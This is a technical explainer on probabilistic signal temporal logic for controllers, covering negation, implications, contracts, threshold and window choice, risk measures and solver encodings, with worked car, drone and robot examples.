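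A hard clause can also limit the uncertainty itself. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (Han, Verhagen and colleagues, 2026) combines three kinds of predicate for a robot that estimates its position from noisy measurements. One kind requires the robot to be inside or outside a region with a given probability, another limits the total variance of the position estimate, and the third limits the speed command. The variance limit can be a hard clause because the robot can calculate the variance of its estimate without knowing its exact position. For future steps, Han and colleagues assume that every measurement will equal its predicted value, and the planned variances are exact only if this holds.

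### Negation

"Not" can mean two things when a predicate contains a probability. The ordinary negation of P(d ≥ 2) ≥ 0.99 is P(d ≥ 2) < 0.99, which is true whenever the original claim is false. The other meaning reverses only the inequality inside the probability, giving P(d < 2) ≥ 0.99, which requires near-certainty that the cars are too close.

| Probability that d ≥ 2 | Claim: P(d ≥ 2) ≥ 0.99 | Ordinary negation: P(d ≥ 2) < 0.99 | Reversal: P(d < 2) ≥ 0.99 |
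|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | true | false | false |
| 0.6 | false | true | false |
| 0.005 | false | true | true |

At a probability of 0.6, neither the claim nor its reversal is true. StSTL uses ordinary negation and PrSTL uses reversal. C2TL has both ordinary ("logical") negation, written ¬, and reversal ("probabilistic" negation), written ∼. Han and colleagues leave negation out of their grammar and build a separate predicate from the reversed inequality when they need a negation. The two kinds of negation agree for a known quantity, so the choice matters only for clauses with a probability.

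The difference can decide whether a safety rule works. Suppose a warning light should come on when "P(d ≥ 2) ≥ 0.99" does not hold. Ordinary negation turns the light on when P(d ≥ 2) is 0.6, whereas reversal keeps it off until a violation is almost certain.

Jha and colleagues prove that the reversal implies the ordinary negation if δ is below 0.5, and that the ordinary negation implies the reversal if δ is above 0.5. The first result holds because the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. If a claim and its reversal were both true, each of these probabilities would be at least 1 − δ. When δ is below 0.5, both would be more than 0.5 and their sum would exceed 1, so the claim must be false if its reversal is true.

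For the other half, suppose the claim is false. The event then has a probability below 1 − δ, so its opposite has a probability above δ. If δ is above 0.5, that probability is more than the required 1 − δ, so the reversal holds. Jha and colleagues use δ = 0.8 to show that a claim and its reversal can then both hold. Their claim is Pr(x > 0) ≥ 0.2 and its reversal is Pr(x ≤ 0) ≥ 0.2. Both are true if x is equally likely to be positive or negative.

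This result helps to check a remark by Li and colleagues that a predicate and its negation can both be true in PrSTL. That requires a failure level above 0.5. In the October 2015 version of their paper, Sadigh and Kapoor allowed ε to range from 0 to 1 and said that a formula and its negation could both hold. The 2016 version limits ε to at most 0.5 and states that the two can never both hold, although both can fail. They cannot both hold even at ε = 0.5, because both probabilities would have to be strictly above 0.5. Li and colleagues cite the 2016 version, so their remark is wrong about the logic they cite, although it is true of the 2015 version.

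In a logic with whole-window thresholds, the writer makes the same choice by placing "not" outside or inside the probability operator. In Quansah and Bonnah's notation, ¬P≥0.99(always[0, 10] (d ≥ 2)) is true when the probability that d stays at or above 2 throughout the window is less than 0.99. Moving the "not" inside gives P≥0.99(¬always[0, 10] (d ≥ 2)), which is true when the probability that d is below 2 at some point in the window is at least 0.99.

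### Implication and the battery rule

An implication φ → ψ is shorthand for "not φ, or ψ", so it inherits whatever "not" means in the logic. Sadigh and Kapoor use one to keep a drone low unless it is confident of its battery charge. With heights measured upward from the ground, the rule is:

always (eventually[0 s, 0.3 s] (height ≥ 0.1 m) → P(log b + noise ≥ bmin) ≥ 0.8)

Here b is the estimated charge, bmin is the lowest acceptable value of its logarithm, and the noise is Gaussian with variance tσ², which grows with time t. The failure level is 0.2. The condition before the arrow concerns the planned height, which the model treats as known, so both kinds of negation give the same result. The rule requires that, at every moment, the drone either stay below 0.1 m for the next 0.3 s or have sufficient charge with probability at least 0.8.

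If σ = 0, the battery clause becomes the hard limit log b ≥ bmin, and the drone flies up toward its target at a height of 0.9 m. For larger σ, the probability reaches 0.8 only if log b is at least bmin + 0.84σ√t. Sadigh and Kapoor's other run uses σ = 10, so at t = 1 s, log b must exceed bmin by at least 8.4. If the logarithm is natural, the estimated charge must be about 4,500 times the minimum. The drone therefore stays below 0.1 m while confidence in the charge is low. No real battery gauge is that inaccurate, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but gives little idea of how cautious the rule would be in practice.

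The rule allows the drone to fly high only if it is sufficiently likely to have enough charge. It doesn't require a fully charged drone to climb, and a drone that never takes off satisfies it. Reaching the target is part of the cost that the controller minimizes, not part of the formula, so satisfying the formula doesn't show that the drone reached the target.

Implications are riskier when the condition before the arrow contains a probability, because their meaning then depends on how the logic defines negation. Suppose the rule is "P(d < 2) ≥ 0.99 → brake" and the probability of safe separation is 0.6. With ordinary negation, the rule means "P(d < 2) < 0.99, or brake". The first part is true, so the car doesn't have to brake. PrSTL's grammar has no arrow, and the only negation it offers for expanding an implication is reversal. The rule then becomes "P(d ≥ 2) ≥ 0.99, or brake" (apart from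 the case of exact equality). The first part is now false, so the car must brake.

Writing out the "or" avoids this. Han and colleagues require a robot to move slowly whenever its position is too uncertain. They write the rule as always[0, 34] (variance low ∨ speed low), with limits of 0.05 for the variance and 0.35 for the speed. In their simulation, the robot moves slowly toward a place where its measurements are better. At step 13 the variance falls below its limit, and the robot speeds up and heads for its goal.

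### Writing down what a component may assume

A battery rule is reliable only if the battery estimate, which another part of the system supplies, is accurate. Li and colleagues record such dependencies in assume-guarantee contracts. A contract lists a component's variables, its assumptions about its surroundings, and its guarantees. A component satisfies the contract if every behavior that meets the assumptions also meets the guarantees. The assumptions and guarantees are both StSTL formulas, so either can mix hard clauses and probability thresholds.

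The aircraft contract assumes that each battery starts between 20 and 100 percent charge and that at least two of the three generators work. It guarantees the connection rules and the battery clauses. A contract for the car's controller might assume that the driver ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s² and that the stated prediction errors are correct, and guarantee the full requirement. If the driver brakes harder, the contract guarantees nothing. Suppose the assumptions hold with probability 0.95, and the separation is safe with probability 0.99 when they do. The overall probability of safe separation is then only known to be at least 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94.

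A small example in the paper shows how the parts fit together. A system has two state variables, and its contract assumes that the first one starts between 1 and 2. The requirement is that two steps later the probability that this variable is at most 1 must be below 0.7:

guarantee: (1 ≤ x₀ ≤ 2) → ¬(P(x₂ ≤ 1) ≥ 0.7)

The subscripts are time steps. Because StSTL uses ordinary negation, the part after the arrow means P(x₂ > 1) > 0.3. With reversal, it would require P(x₂ > 1) to be at least 0.7, which is much stricter.

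Li and colleagues rewrite the guarantee so that it applies only when the assumption holds. They call this canonical form and use it because it makes contracts easier to compare. A contract is compatible if something can satisfy its assumptions and consistent if something can satisfy its guarantees. Their software finds this contract both compatible and consistent. In canonical form, however, a starting value of 0 satisfies the guarantee by breaking the assumption, so consistency doesn't show that the requirement can be met. Checking that requires another search with the assumption imposed.

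That search succeeds here. If x₀ is 1.5, the second variable is 0, and the controller does nothing, then the value stays at 1.5, because noise enters this system only through the control action. But this covers only one starting value, and a supplier who promises the guarantee for every start between 1 and 2 has to show that it holds for all of them.

Contracts also let engineers replace a component without rechecking the whole system. A new contract refines an old one if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much. In the paper's example, a second contract assumes only that x₀ is at most 3 and guarantees that the probability of a value of 2 or less stays below 0.6. A value of 1 or less is no more probable, so its probability also stays below 0.6, which is within the first contract's limit of 0.7. Any component that satisfies the second contract can therefore replace one that satisfies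 the first.

### Drafting errors

People are poor at finding mistakes in STL formulas by reading them, and probability thresholds add more ways to make mistakes. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, whether a set of STL constraints would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a capture-the-flag game on a grid. Their answers were correct 45 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve accuracy with active learning, a teaching method, but it was still not high.

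Evaluating each clause on a few cases with known answers is safer. Probabilities of 0.995, 0.6 and 0.005 are enough to expose most negation errors, and a run tests the implications if every condition before an arrow becomes true at least once.

| Drafting error | How it shows itself |
|---|---|
| Hard clause on a quantity with Gaussian noise | The solver finds no plan, even when the other car is far away. |
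| Failure level of 0 in PrSTL | A clause on a known quantity is false although its inequality holds. |
| Success level entered as the failure level (0.99 instead of 0.01) | A claim and its reversal are both true at a probability of 0.6. |
| Reversal used where ordinary negation was meant | A warning stays off at a probability of 0.6. |
| Threshold placed on each instant where the whole window was meant | Every instant reaches 0.99 in simulation, but far more than 1 percent of windows contain a violation. |
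| Hard command limit that ignores feedback corrections | Logged commands exceed the limit, or the controller cuts them off and separation violations are more frequent than predicted. |
| Hard clause on a status value that updates slowly | The clause holds in the controller's records while the equipment violates it. |
| Implication whose condition never becomes true | The clause passes every test, even after someone replaces its conclusion with a false statement. |
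| "If" written for "only if" | The drone has to climb whenever its battery is full. |
| Contract checked without its assumption | The solver's example starts outside the assumed range. |

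## Choosing the threshold and the window length

A correctly drafted formula can still contain badly chosen numbers. The separation requirement's threshold of 0.99 and window of 10 s are hard to judge separately, because a drive lasts far longer than 10 s. According to the AAA Foundation (2025), a US road-safety research body, American drivers spent an average of 60.4 minutes a day driving in 2024, which is about 360 non-overlapping 10 s windows.

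### From one window to an hour

Suppose that each window is safe with probability at least 0.99 whenever all the earlier windows were safe. The chain rule of probability then gives a lower bound for the hour:

P(all 360 safe) = P(1st safe) × P(2nd safe | 1st safe) × … × P(360th safe | first 359 safe) ≥ 0.99³⁶⁰ ≈ 0.027

The guaranteed chance of an hour without a violation is therefore only 2.7 percent. Each factor in the calculation is conditional on the earlier windows being safe, so the windows don't have to be independent. However, the 0.99 must hold after every safe history. If it is only an average over all windows of all drives, the guaranteed chance falls to zero, because an average of 3.6 unsafe windows per hour allows every hour to contain at least one.

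The real chance may be much higher than 2.7 percent. The bound is exact only if every factor is 0.99, in which case the first unsafe window comes after about 17 minutes on average. The guarantee also depends heavily on the window length.

| Window length | Windows per hour | Guaranteed chance of a safe hour at a threshold of 0.99 | Failure probability per window for one failure in a million hours |
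|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 3,600 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10 s | 360 | 0.027 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 minute | 60 | 0.55 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 0.94 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 hour | 1 | 0.99 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The last column is calculated backwards from a tolerable failure rate. A million hours contain 360 million ten-second windows, so tolerating one failure in that time allows a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ per window. The threshold would have to be 0.9999999972 instead of 0.99.

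Crash statistics can help us judge whether one failure in a million hours is a sensible target. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its crash rates next to a benchmark for human drivers on similar streets. Its figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a November 2026 release from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles on all US roads in the first half of 2026. The table converts these rates from miles to hours using 31 miles per hour, the average speed in the AAA Foundation's survey.

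| Event | Per million miles | Hours of driving per event | Probability per ten-second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury, human benchmark | 3.77 | 8,600 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Crash with any injury, driverless taxis | 0.67 | 48,000 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Crash with serious injury or death, human benchmark | 0.21 | 154,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Target of one failure in a million hours | 0.03 | 1,000,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
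| Crash with serious injury or death, driverless taxis | 0.01 | about 3 million | about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Road death, US average | 0.01 | 3.2 million | 8.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The hours are approximate because the benchmark leaves out freeways, and at lower city speeds the same rate per mile means more hours between crashes. The driverless figure for serious injuries is also based on only about three crashes. Still, the target is clearly within the range of real driving, while a failure probability of 0.01 per window is about 30,000 times the human rate of injury crashes.

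The threshold can be lower, though, because a separation below 2 m is not itself a crash. If one violation in 1,000 led to an injury, a threshold of about 0.9997, or a failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ per window, would match the human benchmark. A threshold of 0.99 would meet it only if no more than about one violation in 31,000 led to an injury. Whoever sets the threshold needs an estimate of the share of violations that lead to an injury, which the formula does not contain.

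### What a rolling controller certifies

The 2.7 percent bound applies to a car that completes each ten-second plan before making the next one. A receding-horizon controller replans after the first 0.1 s of each plan, so its 0.99 is the probability that a plan would be safe if the car followed it to the end.

Replanning with new measurements usually helps. Sadigh and Kapoor's drone began with a plan that passed through the ceiling it had to avoid, because its sensors had collected too little data. Later plans used the added data to correct the error, and the drone reached its goal without a collision. The 0.95 threshold did not prevent the error in the first plan, because the probability was computed from a wrong distribution.

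But a valid certificate for every plan doesn't prove that replanning reduces the risk. Suppose each plan is safe with probability 0.99 if the car follows it, and all the risk falls in the first 0.1 s, perhaps because the car squeezes into a gap. If the controller carries out only that first step and then makes another plan of the same kind, the probability that the car stays safe for 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If all the risk falls in the final second of each plan instead, the certificates are the same, but each new plan postpones the risk again and the car is never in danger.

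For missions with a known end, *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) gives a rule that prevents the controller from taking the same risk again each time it replans. At each step, the controller calculates the probability that the old plan would stay safe from the current state to the end of the mission. The new plan's probability must be at least γ times that value, where γ is at most 1. The probability that the whole mission is safe is then at least the initial probability multiplied by all the γ factors. If a 100-step mission starts at 0.999 and has to keep 0.99, each replanning may lower the probability by about 0.009 percent. In the example with the risky first step, the rest of the old plan is perfectly safe, so the next plan has to be almost perfectly safe too.

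The old plan always satisfies the rule, so the controller always has a plan it can use. But the rule covers only plans that extend to the end of the mission. Wang and Gros leave shorter rolling windows, such as the car's, to future work.

### When no plan is left

If a controller must meet the 0.99 threshold at every step, it can reach a step where no plan is acceptable. Suppose that at the tightest moment of the current plan the predicted separation has a mean of 2.8 m and a standard deviation of 0.3 m. Then the driver ahead brakes harder than expected. Even if the car brakes at its limit of 4 m/s², the mean at that moment is now 2.5 m, so the probability of keeping 2 m is only 0.95. The controller must still issue a command, but none satisfies both clauses.

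When the noise is bounded, designers can prevent this with a terminal constraint, which requires each plan to end in a set of states from which the controller can remain safe under any possible noise. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2018) notes that this approach doesn't generally work for unbounded noise. It instead limits a sum of violation probabilities in which later violations count less, and lets that limit change from step to step so that a solution always exists. However, the limit may rise just when the situation becomes dangerous.

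Another workaround is to ignore an inconvenient measurement and plan from the state that the previous plan predicted. Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025) reject this in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, because the resulting guarantee refers to the start of the run. They compare it to a low probability of a puncture calculated before a trip, which doesn't help a driver who now has a flat tire. They instead plan from the measured state and enlarge the limits by the smallest factor that makes a plan possible. In the car example, the controller might accept 1.8 m until the car has dropped back. For linear systems, they prove that the expected need for such relaxation fades over time. Their method can also enlarge the limits on commands, which a hard clause forbids, but one variant keeps a hard limit on the command the controller is about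 to apply.

Even without noise, a short planning window can also let a system reach a state from which it can no longer meet its requirements. Sadigh and Kapoor's requirements often have no end time, but their drone plans only 0.6 s ahead and their simulated car 2 s. For times beyond the plan, Sadigh and Kapoor "act optimistically" and assume that an "always" requirement holds.

Suppose a car must stay at least 2 m from a stationary car ahead. It approaches at 15 m/s, can brake at up to 4 m/s², and plans 2 s ahead. A full stop takes 28 m, so if the car hasn't started to brake by the time the separation is about 30 m, it can no longer avoid a violation. But two seconds of full braking cover only 22 m, so the car can still find two-second plans that meet the requirement until the separation falls to 24 m.

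The window should therefore be long enough for the car to reach a state where it can stay safe, such as a standstill. Stopping from 30 m/s takes 7.5 s, so a ten-second window is sufficient. Predictions become too uncertain over much longer windows. In Sadigh and Kapoor's model, the other car holds a constant speed that the controller knows only approximately. If the standard deviation of that speed is 0.4 m/s, the standard deviation of the car's predicted position grows to 4 m after 10 s and 24 m after a minute. A threshold of 0.99 at those times requires about 9 m and 56 m of padding, and few roads have room for 56 m.

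### A window with a fixed end

Rolling evaluation has a different problem with deadlines, which can restart with every new plan. Suppose a robot must reach its charger within ten minutes, and the controller applies "eventually[0, 10 min] at the charger" to each new plan. Every plan can have the robot arrive in the ninth minute. But the robot carries out only the first step before the controller replans and the ten minutes start again, so it may never arrive, even though every plan satisfied the formula. Sadigh and Kapoor's algorithm keeps the recent past in the calculation, so a requirement that began earlier still applies.

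A shrinking window has a fixed end, and its start moves forward. In *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints*, Farahani and colleagues begin with a window at least as long as the formula requires. After each step, they record what the system did, treat it as fixed, and plan the remaining steps. The robot's window shrinks from ten minutes to nine and then eight, so the robot has to set off in time.

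They prove that the system satisfies the formula with probability at least 1 − δ if a plan that meets this threshold exists at every step, and they add that only the last step matters. This condition is strong because a feasible last step implies that nothing has gone wrong before it. For the separation requirement, a run that has already fallen below 2 m cannot satisfy the formula, so no plan is acceptable at the last step. If the last step is feasible in only 95 percent of runs, the theorem's reasoning guarantees a probability of 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94, across all runs.

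Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that random disturbances can make a step infeasible. They suggest that the controller either relax the formula and minimize the violation, or drop the threshold for that step and maximize the average robustness. Either response gives the system a sensible action but doesn't restore the guarantee.

### How low the initial risk has to be

For a window with a fixed end, we can calculate how much slack a plan needs at the start. Let pₜ be the probability, given everything observed up to time t, that a violation occurs before the end. If the controller keeps to one plan or feedback rule, pₜ changes only because of new information, and its expected change is zero. For example, a measurement may raise pₜ from 0.01 to 0.05 with probability 0.2 or reduce it to 0 with probability 0.8, which still averages 0.01. A random quantity whose expected next value always equals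 its present value is called a martingale. Wang and Gros rely on the same property when they show that the remaining probability of safety stays constant on average.

The maximal inequality for martingales limits how often such a quantity can reach a high value. For a quantity that is never negative and a level c,

P(pₜ reaches c or more before the end) ≤ p₀ / c

To prove this, suppose each run stops when pₜ first reaches c, or at the end if it never does. The average of p at the stopping times is still p₀, because no step changes the average. At its stopping time, p is at least c in runs that reached c and at least 0 in the others, so c times the share of runs that reached c is at most p₀.

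With c = 0.01, the updated failure probability stays below 0.01 with probability at least 0.999 if p₀ / 0.01 ≤ 0.001. This means p₀ ≤ 10⁻⁵, which is one thousandth of the threshold. The inequality cannot be improved without further information. If one run in 1,000 meets a hazard that raises p to exactly 0.01, and the other runs turn out to be safe, then p₀ is exactly 10⁻⁵.

If a controller's first plan uses its whole allowance, a failure probability of 0.01, that probability will rise above 0.01 in some runs. Its average over all runs must stay at 0.01, so if it never rose above 0.01, it would have to equal 0.01 throughout every run. That is impossible because it must be 0 or 1 at the end.

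The result still holds under replanning if each new plan is at least as safe as the rest of the old one, because p then falls or stays the same on average. It fails for a rolling window because every step adds a new instant, with its own risk, at the far end. Applying the inequality to the whole hour solves this, with pₜ as the probability of a violation before the hour ends. While at least 10 s remain, a violation in the next 10 s is also a violation before the end of the hour, so its probability is never higher than pₜ. If the failure probability for the hour starts at 10⁻⁵, the violation probability therefore stays below 0.01 for every ten-second window with probability at least 0.999. Spread evenly over the hour, 10⁻⁵ is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ per window. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Many systems will do as well with a higher initial risk, but showing that requires an analysis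 of the specific system.

### How bad a violation is

A probability threshold counts a separation of 1.9 m and a collision equally, since both violate the 2 m limit. Safaoui and colleagues argue that chance constraints can lead to poor decisions for this kind of reason, and their risk-based version of STL lets the user replace the probability in each predicate with a different measure of risk. One option is conditional value at risk, which at level 0.01 is the average of the shortfall 2 − d over the worst 1 percent of cases.

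Two plans with the same probability of a violation show the difference.

| | Cautious merge | Risky merge |
|---|---|---|
| Separation in 99.1 percent of cases | 3 m | 3 m |
| Separation in the other 0.9 percent | 1.9 m | 0 m |
| Probability of at least 2 m | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Value at risk of the shortfall, level 0.01 | −1 m | −1 m |
| Average separation in the worst 1 percent | 2.01 m | 0.3 m |

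The cautious merge and the risky one both meet a threshold of 0.99, which is the same condition as a limit of zero on the value at risk. Only the cautious merge meets a requirement that the worst 1 percent of cases average at least 2 m.

Safaoui and colleagues also want risk measures to be coherent, meaning that they satisfy four conditions from financial mathematics. Value at risk fails the condition that a combined risk must not exceed the sum of its parts. Suppose two independent faults each cause a shortfall of 2 m with probability 0.007, and no shortfall otherwise. Each has a value at risk of 0 at level 0.01. At least one fault occurs with probability of about 0.014, so the combined value at risk is 2 m. Conditional value at risk satisfies all four conditions.

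If the prediction error is Gaussian, the choice of measure makes little difference. The required mean separation rises from 2 m plus 2.33 standard deviations to 2 m plus 2.67, which has the same effect as a threshold of 0.996. Severity matters when a distribution has a small, separate group of very bad outcomes, as in the risky merge.

The group's controllers use a more cautious measure than either of these. In *Risk-Bounded Temporal Logic Control of Continuous-Time Stochastic Systems*, Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) assume that the designer knows only the mean and variance of the noise, and require the threshold to hold for every distribution with those values. At a threshold of 0.99, this requires padding of 9.95 standard deviations, or a mean separation of about 5 m when the standard deviation is 0.3 m. The measure is still a chance constraint by definition, so it limits the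 probability of a violation regardless of severity. But for linear predicates the same padding also limits the average of the worst 1 percent of outcomes, because the worst-case values of the two measures are equal when only the mean and variance are known. The measure rejects even the cautious merge, whose mean of 2.99 m is just short of the 3.03 m it would need.

Risk can still compound over time under these measures, because risk-based STL limits the risk at each instant separately, not at the worst moment of a whole run. To cover the window, the designer can apply conditional value at risk to the lowest separation in each window. The scale also matters, because a separation of 0 m could mean a touch at walking pace or a crash at 100 km/h. Predicted impact speed would distinguish the two better.

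An average of the worst cases is also hard to estimate, because there is little data on the rare events it depends on. If the risky merge ends in a collision in 0.4 percent of cases instead of 0.9 percent, the probability of keeping 2 m of separation rises only from 0.991 to 0.996, but the average separation in the worst 1 percent of cases rises from 0.3 m to 1.8 m.

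## Turning the requirement into constraints a controller can solve

At every step, the following car's controller chooses 100 future braking commands. It uses a numerical solver to find the commands that minimize an objective function while satisfying a list of equations and inequalities. The solver can use "braking ≤ 4 m/s²" as it stands, but it can't handle "with probability at least 0.99" or "or". The designer has to rewrite both as constraints that are equivalent to the original or stricter, because looser ones would void the guarantee.

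### From a probability to a cone

Sadigh and Kapoor give the rewriting for predicates of the form αᵀx < 0. Here x is the planned state at some instant, with a constant 1 added so that the inequality can include an offset. The coefficients α are Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The requirement is P(αᵀx < 0) > 1 − ε, and four steps remove the probability:

1. For a given x, αᵀx is a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian quantities, so it is Gaussian too. Its mean is μᵀx and its variance is xᵀΣx.
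2. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives a standard Gaussian variable. Therefore P(αᵀx < 0) = Φ(−μᵀx / √(xᵀΣx)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z.
3. Φ is an increasing function, so this probability exceeds 1 − ε exactly when −μᵀx / √(xᵀΣx) > Φ⁻¹(1 − ε).
4. Multiplying by the standard deviation and rearranging gives μᵀx + Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) √(xᵀΣx) < 0.

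Sadigh and Kapoor write the result as μᵀx − Φ⁻¹(ε)‖Σ^½x‖ < 0. This is the same inequality, because Φ⁻¹(ε) = −Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) and ‖Σ^½x‖ = √(xᵀΣx). Their final constraint is correct, but the printed derivation omits the square root, so it divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.5 m, a programmer working from those intermediate lines would get a margin of 2.33 × 0.25 = 0.58 m, half the correct 1.16 m.

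The result is a second-order cone constraint, named for the cone formed by the points (y, s) with ‖y‖ ≤ s. This cone is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays within it. If the cost is also convex, any plan that is the best in its neighborhood is also the best overall. The constraint is convex only if ε ≤ 0.5. Above that, Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) is negative, so more uncertainty would make the constraint easier to satisfy.

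For the car, let p be its own position and q the uncertain position of the car ahead, so the separation is d = q − p. With x = (p, 1) and α = (1, 2 − q), αᵀx equals 2 − d. The uncertain coefficient multiplies only the constant 1, so the standard deviation of αᵀx is σ for every plan. The cone constraint therefore reduces to the earlier condition on the mean separation, m > 2 + 2.33σ, which requires a mean separation above 3.16 m when σ = 0.5 m.

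The constraint is curved when an uncertain coefficient multiplies a variable the plan controls. If a robot's estimate of a wall's direction has a standard deviation of 0.02 radians, its uncertainty about the wall's position is 0.2 m at a point 10 m along the wall and 0.4 m at 20 m, so the margin depends on the route.

### How much the Gaussian tail contributes

The mean separation of 3.16 m satisfies only the per-instant requirement. For the whole window, the simplest safe method divides the permitted failure probability of 0.01 equally among the 100 instants. The separation limit must then hold at each instant with probability 0.9999, which corresponds to 3.72 standard deviations and a mean separation of 3.86 m. Making the permitted failure probability at each instant 100 times smaller therefore adds only 0.7 m to the required separation.

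This requires little extra margin because a Gaussian tail thins out quickly. If the designer knows only the mean and variance, then by Cantelli's inequality a quantity falls k or more standard deviations below its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + k²). Setting this bound equal to ε gives k = √((1 − ε)/ε), which is why Safaoui and colleagues need 9.95 standard deviations at a threshold of 0.99.

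*Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* covers an intermediate case, where the error is a sum of disturbances with known ranges. It uses the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, which for independent disturbances gives a margin of √(½ ln(1/ε) × the sum of the squared ranges). The middle row below assumes 100 independent disturbances, each spread evenly over a range of 0.17 m, whose sum has a standard deviation of 0.5 m.

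| What the designer knows about the error | Margin above 2 m for 0.99 at each instant | Margin above 2 m for 0.99 over the window |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.16 m | 1.86 m |
| Sum of 100 independent disturbances with known ranges | 2.6 m | 3.7 m |
| Only its mean and variance | 5.0 m | 50 m |

The standard deviation is the same in all three rows, so the 3.86 m result depends mostly on the Gaussian assumption. The 50 m margin protects against an error of 50 m that occurs once in 10,000 instants. A radar might make such an error if it occasionally locks on to a different car, but not while it tracks the right one. A designer who knows the mean and variance of the lowest separation in each window can do better by applying Cantelli's inequality once to the whole window, which gives a margin of 9.95 standard deviations.

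### Switches for "or", "eventually" and "until"

"And" and "always" need no special treatment, because the solver must already satisfy every inequality it is given. Sadigh and Kapoor use the name Convex PrSTL for formulas with only these two operators, and prove that finding the best controller for such a formula is a convex problem if the cost is convex. They don't state it in the theorem, but the dynamics must also be linear, because otherwise the average of two acceptable command sequences may produce an unacceptable path. Their algorithm handles nonlinear dynamics by linearizing them again at each step.

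The car's requirement is in the convex fragment. In its per-instant form, or after the equal split, it becomes about 200 linear inequalities.

"Or" requires a choice. Suppose the car may either keep its distance or move into the next lane, at least 3 m to the side. Let m be its mean separation and y its mean sideways position, with standard deviations σ and τ. The designer adds two switches, b₁ and b₂, each of which is 0 or 1, and a constant M larger than any possible violation:

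2 + 2.33σ − m ≤ M(1 − b₁)

3 + 2.33τ − y ≤ M(1 − b₂)

b₁ + b₂ ≥ 1

If b₁ is 1, the first line is the ordinary separation constraint. If b₁ is 0, the right-hand side is so large that the line has no effect. The last line forces the solver to turn on at least one switch.

"Eventually" needs one switch per instant, so a window of 100 instants needs 100 switches. Over 20 instants, φ₁ until φ₂ expands into 20 alternatives, one for each instant at which φ₂ could hold. Together they contain 210 conditions, although an encoding can share many of them.

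Sadigh and Kapoor's encoding gives each formula two switches at each instant, one to enforce the formula and one to enforce its negation, because a PrSTL formula and its negation can both be false. Jha and colleagues need only one switch per constraint in C2TL when the permitted failure probability is below 0.5.

Each switch can double the number of combinations. A solver usually starts by letting the switches take fractional values and solving that easier problem. It then branches on one switch at a time, discarding branches that cannot beat the best plan so far. This often works well, but the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. For the convex fragment, Sadigh and Kapoor give an amount of computation that grows with the cube of the number of constraints.

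They report that every optimization in their experiments took less than 2 s. Their controllers work in steps of 0.03 and 0.1 s, so that figure doesn't show that the method runs in real time. Li and colleagues' aircraft power controller is clearly fast enough, because it replans every 10 s and takes 0.05 s on average, and 0.24 s at worst, to solve a problem with more than 400 variables.

A stricter threshold barely increases computing time, because only the number Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) changes. Jha and colleagues found that their method's computing time hardly depended on the permitted failure probability, while a planner based on random sampling took much longer as the threshold became stricter.

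### Dividing the permitted failure probability

An equal split is safe but often stricter than necessary. It relies on Boole's inequality, which bounds the total failure probability by the sum of the failure probabilities at each instant. This sum is exact only if no two failures can happen together, not when the constraints are independent, as Jha and colleagues write. For 100 independent instants with a failure probability of 0.0001 each, the true total is 0.00995, close to the sum of 0.01. The difference is much larger when violations last for many instants.

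Their encoding of obstacles also wastes part of the allowance. For an obstacle with four faces, the equal split gives each face a quarter, even though the solver can switch off the constraints for three of them.

Jha and colleagues recover some of this by distributing the risk unequally. Their algorithm first solves the problem with equal shares and fixes the switches at the values it found. For each constraint that the plan satisfies with room to spare, such as one for a stretch of road far from any obstacle, it computes the plan's actual probability of violating the constraint and lowers the constraint's share halfway to that value. It divides the freed probability equally among the constraints that hold with no room to spare, then solves the problem again. It repeats these adjustments until the objective improves by less than 1 percent. The guarantee remains valid because the total allowance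 never changes.

In the car example, suppose the separation is tight at only 10 instants and has a mean of at least 6 m at each of the other 90. Those 90 instants are at least eight standard deviations from a violation, so they use almost none of the allowed failure probability. Each of the 10 tight instants can then have a failure probability of nearly 0.001, which lowers the required mean from 3.86 m to 3.55 m. With only one tight instant, the required mean would be close to 3.16 m.

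In the paper's test, a vehicle crossed a map with uncertain walls and obstacles at a total permitted risk of 0.01. Dividing that risk unequally shortened the path by 6 percent, after four iterations and 119 seconds. The method remains cautious for reasons other than how the risk is divided. In a separate case study, where a car passes a truck that may change lanes, the permitted failure probability was 0.015, but the synthesized plan failed in simulation at a rate of only 0.0004.

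The solver could in principle choose the shares and the commands together. Farahani and colleagues decided against this because the shares enter the constraints through a logarithm or a Gaussian quantile. Treating the shares as unknowns would make the constraints nonlinear, and the number of extra unknowns would grow with the length of the formula.

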